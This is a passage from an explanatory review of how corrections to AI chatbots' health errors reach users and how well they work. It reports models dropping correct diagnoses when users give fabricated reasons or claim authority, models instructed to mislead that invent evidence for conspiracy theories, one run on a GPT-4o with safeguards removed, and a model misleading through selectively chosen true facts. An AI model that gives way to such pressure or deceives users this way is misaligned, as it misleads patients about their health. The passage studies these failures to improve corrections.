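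Lee's figures leave out wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer, so the true ratios for Qwen3-4B are probably somewhat lower. In the other rows, the clinician's argument is also evidence, and may be good evidence, but the ratio measures only what the model's agreement adds to it. For GPT-4o, that is almost nothing. If a patient tells such a chatbot that her doctor disagrees and it changes its answer, she still has little more than her doctor's opinion to go on.

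None of the results in the table justifies a complete change of mind. Reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and even when it retracts its first answer, that answer is still more likely right than wrong. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the wide differences between models matter more than the exact figures. Users cannot easily tell which kind of model they are talking to.

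The way the clinician argued also mattered, but its effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one (45.7%) than when the clinician simply asserted it (16.5%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without.

A claim to authority can change a model's answer even without an argument. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 exam-style clinical questions, along with an answer attributed to a clinician of a particular rank. They measured how often the model adopted the clinician's answer when its own had been different. For GPT-4o, the rate was 2.0% when the answer came from a medical student, 5.4% from an attending physician (a fully qualified hospital doctor) and 12.8% from a specialist. For Claude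 Sonnet 5, the rates were 3.5%, 7.4% and 14.4%. Qwen3.7-plus was less sensitive to rank, at 3.1%, 6.3% and 5.8%.

Reasons had a much larger effect than rank, even when they were invented. In a second experiment, GPT-4o answered first and was then told that it was wrong. It switched from a right answer to a particular wrong one 1.2% of the time when the user gave no reason or rank, and 31.2% of the time when the user added a plausible but fabricated explanation. When the message said that three physicians unanimously preferred the wrong answer, the model switched 22.0% of the time, but only 0.7% of the time if the message also said that a clinical guideline supported the original answer. The model had no way to check whether the guideline or the physicians existed.

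The chatbot's stated confidence is little help in judging such a change. When clinicians gave no reasons, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 whether its final answer was right or wrong. Repeating the objection doesn't reliably show which answer is right either. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o ten times in a row that they disagreed with a correct diagnosis, it changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of cases, but usually soon changed back. Someone who stopped before it changed back would leave with a wrong diagnosis.

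### Telling the chatbot what is wrong

Objections to an AI system's error work better when they include the correction. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 patient cases in stages, many of them real hospital admissions. At each stage, an AI system received only the results available by then and recommended tests, treatment or discharge. When a system made its first serious error, the researchers re-ran the case from that point with different kinds of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and asked it to reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated what the systems did in 150 of the cases, without knowing which feedback each system had received.

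The bare rejection resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next stage, and the structured correction resolved 73.6%. The same correction written as ordinary prose did about as well (72.6%), so the improvement came from the content rather than the layout. Many of the systems' errors left out urgent actions, as in the audit of severe errors by Wu and colleagues, and a system told only that its answer is wrong has little indication that something is missing.

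Resolving the error did not always make the case safe. A new, unrelated problem that could cause moderate or severe harm appeared within two stages of 30.2% of structured corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections. Only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a recovery with no new problem of this kind. The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated. The gap between 30.2% and 19.7% is uncertain, with a margin of about 2 to 19 points. Clinicians also often disagree about what counts as harmful, and in a pilot for the study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds agreed only slightly more than chance would produce.

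This study tested corrections given to the AI, not to people who had believed it. But it shows how hard it is for a patient to get a correction from a chatbot. A vague objection will usually fail to fix a real error, and the specific one that would fix it requires the knowledge she was asking for. Even a good correction may no longer be right when her dose changes or she starts another drug.

### How a correction reaches the person who read the error

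A correction is most likely to reach the user when she notices the problem while the chat is still open, because she is waiting for the reply and will probably read it. But first she needs a reason to doubt the answer. She is unlikely to find one in the cited sources, since people rarely open them, or in the answer itself, since the lay people whom Shekar and colleagues tested judged most of the inaccurate AI answers valid. DeVerna and colleagues argue that fluent, confident prose also keeps users from complaining about errors, because they see no sign that something went wrong. The woman with the supplement got her correction only because she happened to mention her dose.

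Suppose instead that she closes the chat and asks again a week later. The answer may be different, since the quality of chatbots' health advice varies with the model and even the wording of the question. But a right answer in a new chat may not mention the wrong one, which would leave her with two conflicting answers and no indication of which to trust. In the eye-tracking experiment on news stories, a true explanation worked somewhat less well when it didn't mention the error it replaced. She could also get the same wrong answer again and take it as confirmation.

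The provider may fix the problem without telling anyone who has already seen it. Google did something like this in January 2026 with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The Guardian had reported that summaries about liver blood tests gave ranges of numbers with little context and ignored a patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Someone with liver disease could have wrongly concluded that her result was normal and put off follow-up care. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google then removed the summaries for two searches, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and the other about liver function tests.

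IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of those searches could at first still bring up a summary. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, checks some hours after the Guardian's report found no summary for any of the variations tested, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in its separate AI Mode.

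Removing a summary protects people who search later, but it does nothing for someone who has already read it. Her reversal fraction is 0 because she has received no correction. Gizmodo mentions no message to people who had already seen the summaries. Google's public position also left it little to tell them. It said that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate and supported by good websites, and that it doesn't comment on individual removals. A court order to stop repeating a claim also doesn't reach people who have already read it. DeVerna and colleagues describe one such order, a preliminary ruling in May 2026 in which a Munich court told Google to stop repeating false claims that AI Overviews had made about certain publishers.

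News coverage can fill some of the gap by chance. In several of the checks Storyboard18 describes, the Guardian's article was the top search result, so a person who had searched about liver tests might have learned that the earlier summary was in doubt, but only if she searched again and recognised her own question in the story.

A doctor can give a fuller correction, but only if the patient mentions the chatbot or the doctor asks about it. In the bromide case, the doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once the patient was lucid enough to explain what he had done. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may never connect a delayed diagnosis with that conversation, and their doctor may treat the illness without contradicting the advice.

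How many people a correction reaches by these routes depends on how often they challenge an answer, ask again or take it to a clinician. Companies could estimate the first two from their conversation records, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that companies give outside researchers no way to collect those records. Surveys provide only indirect evidence. In one from early 2026 that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of American adults who used AI for health advice said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. People who want a quick or private answer may be less inclined to check it with a doctor, although these figures don't establish that.

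### Notices to people who have already seen an error

Providers could instead contact the people who saw the error. Facebook tried this during the COVID-19 pandemic, though with false posts written by people, not AI answers. In April 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) announced that the company would show messages to users who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful falsehoods it had since removed. The messages directed users to a World Health Organization page of debunked myths but, BuzzFeed News reported, did not identify the false post. Users would have had to work out for themselves which of their beliefs the message was about.

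That December, Facebook replaced these messages with personal notifications that it had removed a post the user had interacted with. Clicking on the notification brought up a small image of the post, where the user had seen it, how she had engaged with it and why it was false. This is much closer to debunking, and it connects the correction to the error. Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, wrote that the company had made the change after researching what people found most helpful. He gave no figures on whether either version changed anyone's beliefs. Neither version reached people who had read a false post without reacting to it.

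A chatbot company could more easily identify who received a wrong answer, at least among users with accounts, because the recipient is the person who asked and the company doesn't need a "like" to find her. Finding the errors would be harder. In April 2020, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million posts based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles, because its software could match copies of the same false story. Chatbots write a new answer each time, and whether it is wrong can depend on who is asking. "These are safe together" may be true for most people who take the sleep supplement but dangerous for someone on a blood thinner. To warn the right people, a company would have to search private health conversations, which many users might not want. It could not reach people who run an open model on their own computers, because only they have a record of the chat.

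It is unclear whether any AI provider tells users about past errors in health answers. In the August 2026 update of their article, DeVerna and colleagues described a system in which users had no way to report harm and nobody outside the company had a record of it. They want users to have a right to their own health conversations, so they can show them to a doctor, and they want companies to report harmful exchanges as drug makers report side effects. Either measure would make it easier for a doctor or regulator to find an error, but someone would still have to tell the user. DeVerna and colleagues also doubt that companies will volunteer problem cases against their own commercial interest, and telling a customer that last month's medical advice was wrong would clearly go against that interest.

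## Corrections by the same chatbot, another AI or a person

If a correction reaches the woman with the sleep supplement, it could come from the chatbot that made the error, another AI system or her pharmacist. The source could affect whether she stops believing the wrong answer and how much she trusts the chatbot the next time she asks about her health. In the most direct experiment so far, the source made a clear difference only to trust.

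### A chatbot that corrects its own health error

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat online for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which asked about their day and their favourite dish. Drew then turned to health and stated a common myth as fact. The myths were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the myth, chatted a little more, received a correction and rated the myth again.

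Sen and Lee randomly assigned each person to a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot named Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. Each correction debunked the myth rather than just retracting it. The chatbots asked people for their reasons, challenged the myth with evidence and invited them to reconsider. Afterwards people rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise. The figures below are all group averages on a 7-point scale.

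| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of about 0.8 points in trustworthiness and expertise probably are not. People who saw Dr. Kerry correct Drew's mistake rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, about the same as others rated Drew's after it corrected the mistake itself. In written comments, people often took Drew's self-correction as a sign of honesty, but one person in the Dr. Kerry group thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

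Sen and Lee's study is the closest match to the supplement case, because a chatbot made a health error and a chatbot corrected it. But the finding that all three corrections worked equally well is weaker than it looks. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people but included only 102 in their statistical tests, and the main text does not explain why the other 18 are missing. With groups this small, Dr. Kerry's correction could plausibly have reduced belief by as much as one point more than Drew's, which would be over a third of the total drop in belief.

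The study also can't show how much of the initial answer's effect any correction removed, because Sen and Lee did not ask what people believed before Drew spoke and every group received a correction. Suppose belief in the spinach myth averaged 5.5 after Drew's statement and 2.7 after the correction. If it had been 2.7 before the chat, the reversal fraction would be 1. If it had been 2, the fraction would be 0.8. If it had been 5, Drew would have added only half a point, and the correction would mostly have reduced a belief people already held. The last possibility is quite likely, because Sen and Lee deliberately chose common misconceptions.

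The result on trust has a similar gap. Nobody rated Drew before the error, and no group talked to a chatbot that made no error, so the study shows only that Drew was more credible when it corrected itself than in the other two groups. It may still have lost some credibility. Drew also never acknowledged the mistake in those two groups. A chatbot that agreed with Dr. Kerry's correction might have kept just as much trust, which would mean the benefit comes from admitting the error rather than from explaining it.

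Sen and Lee also argue that a friendly relationship makes self-correction more effective. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), while the correlations in the other two groups were close to zero. The difference from the Dr. Kerry group was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the same test shows no significant difference from the webpage group (p of about 0.09).

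The paper reports that four measures of the conversation and relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.38. The reported statistics fit a regression with no constant term, where the percentage doesn't measure how much of the difference between people the model explains. A model that predicted the same 2.79-point fall for everyone would already score about 75%. The link between friendliness and correction therefore needs testing in a larger study before designers rely on it.

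The myths were also mild. Someone who overrates spinach loses little by admitting it, and Drew made only one error in one session.

### When an AI sets out to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran much larger experiments in which an AI system changed people's minds and another conversation changed them back. The experiments were about conspiracy theories, not health. American adults each named a theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence.

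The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Among the 1,092 participants, average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it.

The researchers then corrected everyone who had heard the case for a theory. Participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The model argued for the theories just as readily, and the results were similar.

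| | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief after the misleading conversation | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Reversal fraction, using people's own first rating as baseline | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Fall among people who heard only the case against the theory | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Share of the gap between misled people and this second group that the correction closed | 0.75 | 0.62 |

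The reversal fractions are 19.2/13.6 and 15.4/11.9, so both corrections more than undid the rise in belief. The last row uses a more demanding comparison. In the first experiment, the misleading conversation left people 25.7 points above those who had heard only the case against their theory (13.6 + 12.1), and the correction closed 19.2 of those points. People who were misled and then corrected therefore still believed the theory more than those who had heard only the case against it. The comparison is rough, because the chatbots arguing against the theories could also invent evidence and had a different task from the correcting one. But it resembles a real situation, in which a woman who gets a wrong answer and a good correction may end up better informed than if she had never asked, but less well informed than if the first answer had been right.

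Several features of the experiments make a fraction above 1 less likely for a health error. The most important is that the chatbot misled people deliberately, and the researchers told them so in a written notice. People can reasonably ignore everything a chatbot said once they learn that it was misleading them on purpose. They have less reason to do that when a health chatbot retracts an honest mistake, because its first answer may still have had some basis. The written notice is a form of source discreditation, and the conversation that followed was a debunking. Everyone received both, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

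People also rated their belief straight after the correction, when they had just confirmed that they had probably been exposed to false claims, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers expected. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such guessing has little effect in online experiments. They used people's own first ratings as a baseline, which also has some support because people in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs after talking to an AI about an unrelated topic. But no one gave a third rating without having been corrected. The ratings were also immediate, so we can't tell from them whether the belief returned a week later.

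In another experiment in the same paper, corrections worked even when they came from a different AI than the one that had made the false claims. The experiment had 1,272 people talk to one of four newer models, which again had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. GPT-4o gave all the corrections, and they again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Among people whom the first AI had argued out of a theory, the corrections did not undo the drop in belief.

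The correcting model had a large advantage, though, because it could read the first chatbot's instructions. A second chatbot that a patient asks about her supplement would have to work out for itself which answer was wrong.

A correction that only rebuts false statements may also miss true statements that mislead. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, by selecting facts that made them look plausible. A health chatbot could do the same by accident. For example, "Many people take this supplement for sleep without problems" may be true but could mislead someone on a blood thinner.

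### AI correctors and human ones

Most comparisons of AI and human correctors use false claims that people wrote. They can show whether an AI label makes a correction less effective, but not what happens when an AI corrects its own error.

Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*, tested corrections on 1,576 American parents of children who had not completed the HPV vaccine course, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. Some parents saw a post on a mock Reddit page claiming that the vaccine raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. An identically worded correction followed from either a bot named "AI_checker" or an ordinary user.

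Other parents saw a longer conversation, in which a new user replied that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. For some of these parents, nobody corrected this second false claim. For others, the bot repeated its first correction, or the bot or a user answered the new claim directly. A control group saw none of the posts. The table shows how accurate parents' beliefs about each claim were on a 5-point scale, where higher is more accurate.

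| What parents saw | First claim (autoimmune disease) | Second claim (children don't need it) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| First claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | |
| First claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | |
| Both claims, second uncorrected | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Both claims, bot repeated its first correction | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Both claims, bot answered the second | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Both claims, user answered the second | 3.50 | 3.61 |

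After a single false claim, parents who saw the bot's correction had more accurate beliefs than the control group, while parents who saw the user's correction did not differ reliably from the control group. This doesn't show that the bot's correction worked better than the user's, because the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Only 46% to 60% of parents could say who had given the first correction. No group saw the first claim without a correction, so the fraction of its effect that the corrections reversed is unknown. Neither correction changed parents' overall attitude to the vaccine.

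Once the second claim appeared, none of the groups differed reliably from the control group or from each other. Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change. But the second claim left little to correct, since parents who saw it uncorrected had almost the same beliefs (3.60) as those who saw nothing (3.58). For the first claim, parents who saw the longer conversation still scored 0.16 to 0.24 above the control group, close to the bot's original gain of 0.27. The second claim may have reduced the benefit without removing it. *One Dose Is Not Enough*, a study of corrective information about COVID-19, likewise found that the benefit shrank when misinformation followed. The same may happen when a worried user raises a new objection after each correction.

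A correction can be more persuasive when it is attributed to a health authority than to an AI chatbot. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 adults in China the false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction attributed to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to no particular source. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine. Agreement was about 0.4 points higher when the label named the health authority than when it named the chatbot, and naming the chatbot did no better than naming no source. The label accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. The experiment had no uncorrected group, so it can only compare the corrections with each other.

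In *AI Can Correct but Not Convince*, 996 people watched a TikTok-style video containing a health myth. Most then watched a debunking video with a human or AI-generated presenter, and the rest saw no correction. Both kinds of debunking video reduced belief in the myth by about 25% compared with no correction, with no statistically significant difference between them. People found the human presenters more credible and were more willing to share their videos, but people inclined to defer to AI did not have this preference. Because everyone saw the myth, the 25% is not the fraction of the myth's effect that the corrections undid.

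Who makes a correction seems to affect people's opinion of the correction more than their belief in the claim. Similarly, *Trust the crowd* compared human fact-checks on the social network X and found that ordinary users' notes lowered confidence in false claims about as much as experts' checks did. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that people rate health advice from nurses as more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but that the content of the advice often matters more than its source.

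People's opinions of AI correctors depend partly on what the correctors do. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, asked 480 people about fact-checks on health and social topics. People thought less of checks attributed to AI alone, but rated those made jointly by a human and an AI as higher in quality. Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, found that AI correctors lost credibility when they appealed to authority. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust depended on whether people thought of machines as objective or as lacking human judgement. A chatbot that cites the pharmacist's professional body might benefit from that body's authority, as Xu and colleagues' label did, or lose credibility by seeming to claim that authority for itself.

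A second AI can also be wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested an early chatbot's fact-checks of political headlines. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not reliably improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human checks did. People believed true headlines less when the AI called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but an unsure answer could still make people more likely to believe a false claim.

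In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants were more likely to accept the chatbot's correct answers when another AI source confirmed them. But two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and checking one against the other would then make a user more confident in the error.

### When the correction contradicts what people think

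People also judge a corrector by whether they like what it tells them. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a false report that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. They then corrected it with an automated fact-check stating that gun ownership had not changed. Even after the correction, supporters of gun control believed the report more than opponents did.

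In a second study, researchers told 1,072 people that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. People in the 97% group believed the report about half a point less on a 7-point scale, and their belief depended less on their political views. Each one-point difference in views went with 0.28 points more belief in the report in that group, compared with 0.43 in the 67% group. People rated the system as less reliable when the correction hurt their political side.

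Some of this is sensible. If a system is right 67% of the time on both true and false claims, its verdict of "false" is about twice as likely when the claim really is false. Someone who was 70% sure of the claim should still be about 53% sure after that verdict. If the system were 97% accurate, the same person should be only about 7% sure. People's actual beliefs differed much less, perhaps because many doubted the 97% figure. On a 7-point scale of reliability, they rated the more accurate system 4.99 on average and the other 4.53.

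The study had no uncorrected group, so the researchers compared its participants with about 1,500 people from their earlier experiments who read the same kind of claim with no correction. The correlation between views on gun control and belief in the claim was 0.44 for those people, 0.34 after a correction from the 67% system and 0.23 after one from the 97% system. So corrections weakened the influence of prior beliefs without removing it. Gun control is a political issue, and few people feel as strongly about a sleep supplement. But a woman who has long believed that herbal products are gentler than drugs might still look for reasons to dismiss the correction, and an easy one would be that it came from an AI.

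She could be less resistant to a clinician's correction if it urges caution. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025), 1,606 American adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. When a radiologist alone judged the risk low and recommended another scan in six months, 63% chose to wait. When an AI system estimated a higher risk and recommended immediate tests, but the radiologist advised waiting, only 48% chose to wait and the rest wanted immediate tests. The radiologist also received a lower rating, 6.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

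If the AI's alarm was false, about 15 percentage points of its effect on people's choices remained even though the radiologist contradicted it. The experiment didn't establish which of them was right, and people saw both opinions together, so it is only a rough model of a correction. When the AI was reassuring and the radiologist recommended more tests, people agreed with the radiologist as much as when there was no AI. A pharmacist who tells the woman to stop taking the supplement therefore probably has an easier task than a doctor who tells a frightened patient that a chatbot's warning was mistaken.

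Doctors' corrections can also lower patients' trust in the chatbot. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, patients checked chatbots' answers against what their doctors had told them, and trusted the chatbot more when the two agreed and less when they conflicted. This helps patients only if the doctor is right, and a doctor who relies on the same sort of AI may be wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians struggled to learn from the results they saw that all the patients were equally sensitive.

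### Trust that the chatbot has not earned

There is a good practical case for having the chatbot correct itself. The correction reaches the user in the same conversation as the error and, in Sen and Lee's experiment, reduced belief in the error about as much as corrections from other sources did. It may also keep the user from giving up on a source that is usually right. When the correction comes from elsewhere, people may accept the facts but lose trust in the source that got them wrong. Sen and Lee point to the same pattern in research on news organisations, where retractions make readers' beliefs more accurate but lower their trust in the outlet.

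But that loss of trust may be justified. An error is a reason to doubt the chatbot as well as its claim about the supplement, and a user who forgets to doubt the chatbot will be more exposed to its next error. Across Costello and colleagues' four pooled experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction it argued. Preserving a user's trust therefore makes it easier for AI to mislead her as well as to correct her.

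People's trust is also a poor guide to accuracy. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale among people the chatbot had misled, compared with 0.37 among people it had argued out of a theory. The misled group also rated the arguments as stronger. They had not yet learned of the deception, and the paper does not report their trust after they did.

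A self-correction should restore trust only if reliable chatbots correct a larger share of their errors than unreliable ones do. Suppose a reliable chatbot answers 5% of drug questions wrongly and an unreliable one 30%. A user who is 80% sure that hers is reliable should be only 40% sure after one error. If reliable chatbots catch 40% of their own errors in time and unreliable ones catch 10%, a self-correction should bring her back up to 73%. If both catch the same share, she should stay at 40%, regardless of how the chatbot apologizes. These figures are invented, and users can't find out the real ones.

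Sen and Lee scripted Drew's self-correction, so it was not evidence that Drew could find mistakes. One participant nevertheless took it as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Drew had not changed, and a commercial chatbot that corrects itself in one chat usually learns nothing that carries over to other users' chats. A self-correction also deserves little credit if the chatbot gives way to almost any objection, as GPT-4o did with the simulated clinicians.

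Repeated errors would probably wear down this kind of goodwill. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a review of research on robots, reports that people's trust recovered better when a robot fixed its own mistake without asking than when it waited for approval or did nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises gradually stop working when robots keep making mistakes, and that breaking a promise damages trust more than simpler repairs do. Robots' mistakes are visible, however, while a patient may never discover most of a chatbot's health errors. She could see one polite self-correction and miss the errors that should have reduced her trust.

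Sen and Lee recommend that designers treat small talk and personal conversation as groundwork for later corrections. Their advice rests on the weakest part of their evidence, and they note in their own review of earlier research that a social connection with a chatbot makes people more susceptible to its misinformation. The advice would also suit companies that want users to stay. A more cautious design would keep the chatbot's self-correction, which is quick and seems to work, and add an outside source, such as a health authority or a pharmacist. Xu and colleagues' results give this design some support, as do the higher ratings that Zhang and colleagues found for humans and AI working together, though neither experiment tested it on an AI's own error.

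Ratings of trustworthiness can't show which design is safer. A better test would have the chatbot answer several more health questions after the correction, some wrongly, and count how often people accept the right answers and check the wrong ones. Sen and Lee's participants rated Drew after the correction, but Drew did not give them another health answer.

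## What a correction has to say

A chatbot that got a drug interaction wrong could follow up with a general notice that AI makes mistakes, a one-line retraction or a full debunking. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, compared messages of this kind using an article written by ChatGPT, with both a baseline group and an uncorrected group. They avoided health topics for ethical reasons, so the article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and rich people eventually benefit everyone. In pilot tests, people tended to have heard of the theory without knowing its details or holding a firm view.

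### A misleading article by ChatGPT

The first experiment divided 603 American adults into six groups. The baseline group read about the retirement of a fictional radio host. The other five read the same one-sided 529-word article, credited to a human author in one group and to ChatGPT in four. Of the four ChatGPT groups, the first read only the article. The second began with a passage praising AI's access to knowledge and its safeguards. The third began with a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes make things up, a form of source discreditation given in advance. The fourth saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

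After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements, including one that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. The AI article increased agreement under either name. Neither the disclaimer nor the discrediting passage detectably reduced this effect, although the passage did lower people's general trust in AI. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these readers did not know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

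They therefore added a debunking in the second experiment, with 620 people. The new article contained seven misleading arguments for the theory, with invented experts and statistics. The discrediting passage was longer, at 301 words, and warned that AI can invent evidence of this kind. The 77-word debunking came after the article and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. It added that critics fault the theory for mostly benefiting the wealthy while creating few jobs and little growth. One group read the debunking, one read the discrediting passage and one read both.

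The paper's test statistics let us calculate reversal fractions. When groups are about equal in size, the difference between two group averages is proportional to the square root of its F statistic. In the second experiment, F was 37.51 for the uncorrected article against the baseline and 6.98 for the debunking against the uncorrected article. The square roots are 6.12 and 2.64, so the debunking removed 2.64/6.12, or 0.43, of the article's effect. The table gives the other fractions, with a rough 95% range that allows for chance differences between the groups.

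| Text added to the AI article | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer afterwards | 0.10 (−0.5 to 0.5) | not tested |
| Discrediting passage beforehand | 0.11 (−0.4 to 0.5) | 0.30 (0 to 0.6) |
| Debunking afterwards | not tested | 0.43 (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Passage beforehand and debunking afterwards | not tested | 0.76 (0.5 to 1.1) |

The ranges are wide. The debunking had a statistically significant effect and the passage alone did not, but the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't show that debunking works better than the passage. The combination did better than the debunking alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because the group that received it did not differ detectably from the baseline. But the best estimate is that about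 a quarter of the effect remained.

The debunking was also fairly mild. It conceded that some people support the theory, and it did not answer the seven arguments one by one. Spearing and colleagues think this may explain its modest effect. A pharmacist can be much more definite about a drug interaction than anyone can be about tax policy. But the participants had no personal reason to want the article to be true, whereas someone who badly needs sleep might have one.

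### Average effects across many experiments

A fraction of 0.43 is close to what pooled results imply, although researchers disagree sharply about how to pool them. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects on misinformation in general (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but that a good deal of the misinformation's influence persisted afterward (d of 0.75 to 1.06). Two of the same psychologists, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, published a 2023 meta-analysis on false claims about science, including health. They reported that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful, with an effect in the paper's corrected version (d = 0.11) too small to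 distinguish from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to how Chan and Albarracín averaged their data. Some of the 245 effects measured how much a correction reduced belief, and others measured how much of the false belief remained. Chan and Albarracín counted the remaining belief as negative and averaged all the effects together. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five would score plus five for the weight lost and minus five for the weight still to lose, which averages to zero even though the diet worked.

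Simmons analysed the two kinds of effect separately and found d = 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracín's figure for correction, from a slightly different statistical model, is 0.39. In their 2025 paper, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín say they never claimed that corrections had no effect. They combined the two kinds partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. They had also seen signs that researchers were leaving both weak corrections and cases where little misinformation persisted unpublished, and these biases seemed to cancel out when the effects were combined. Even if they do, an average in which success and failure offset each other doesn't show whether corrections work. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* found that even the combined effect became statistically significant under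 some other methods of analysis.

The separate figures also give a rough reversal fraction, the share of the initial effect that a correction removes. The initial effect is the correction effect plus the effect that persisted, so the fraction is the correction effect divided by that sum. For science claims, Simmons's figures give 0.48/(0.48 + 0.39), or 0.55. For the 2017 meta-analysis, the fraction is between 0.52 and 0.64. The correction effects in the two meta-analyses differ by a factor of about three, but both imply that corrections remove a little over half of the initial effect. An average of zero on Chan and Albarracín's combined measure would mean that corrections removed exactly half.

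The correction effects probably differ so much because the false claims themselves had different effects. In the 2017 meta-analysis, misinformation shifted people's beliefs by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, so corrections had a lot to undo. People often have beliefs about scientific questions before an experiment, so one more false claim changes those beliefs less. Across 24 studies with 6,086 people, corrections of health misinformation on social media had an average effect of 0.40, almost the same as corrections of science claims in general.

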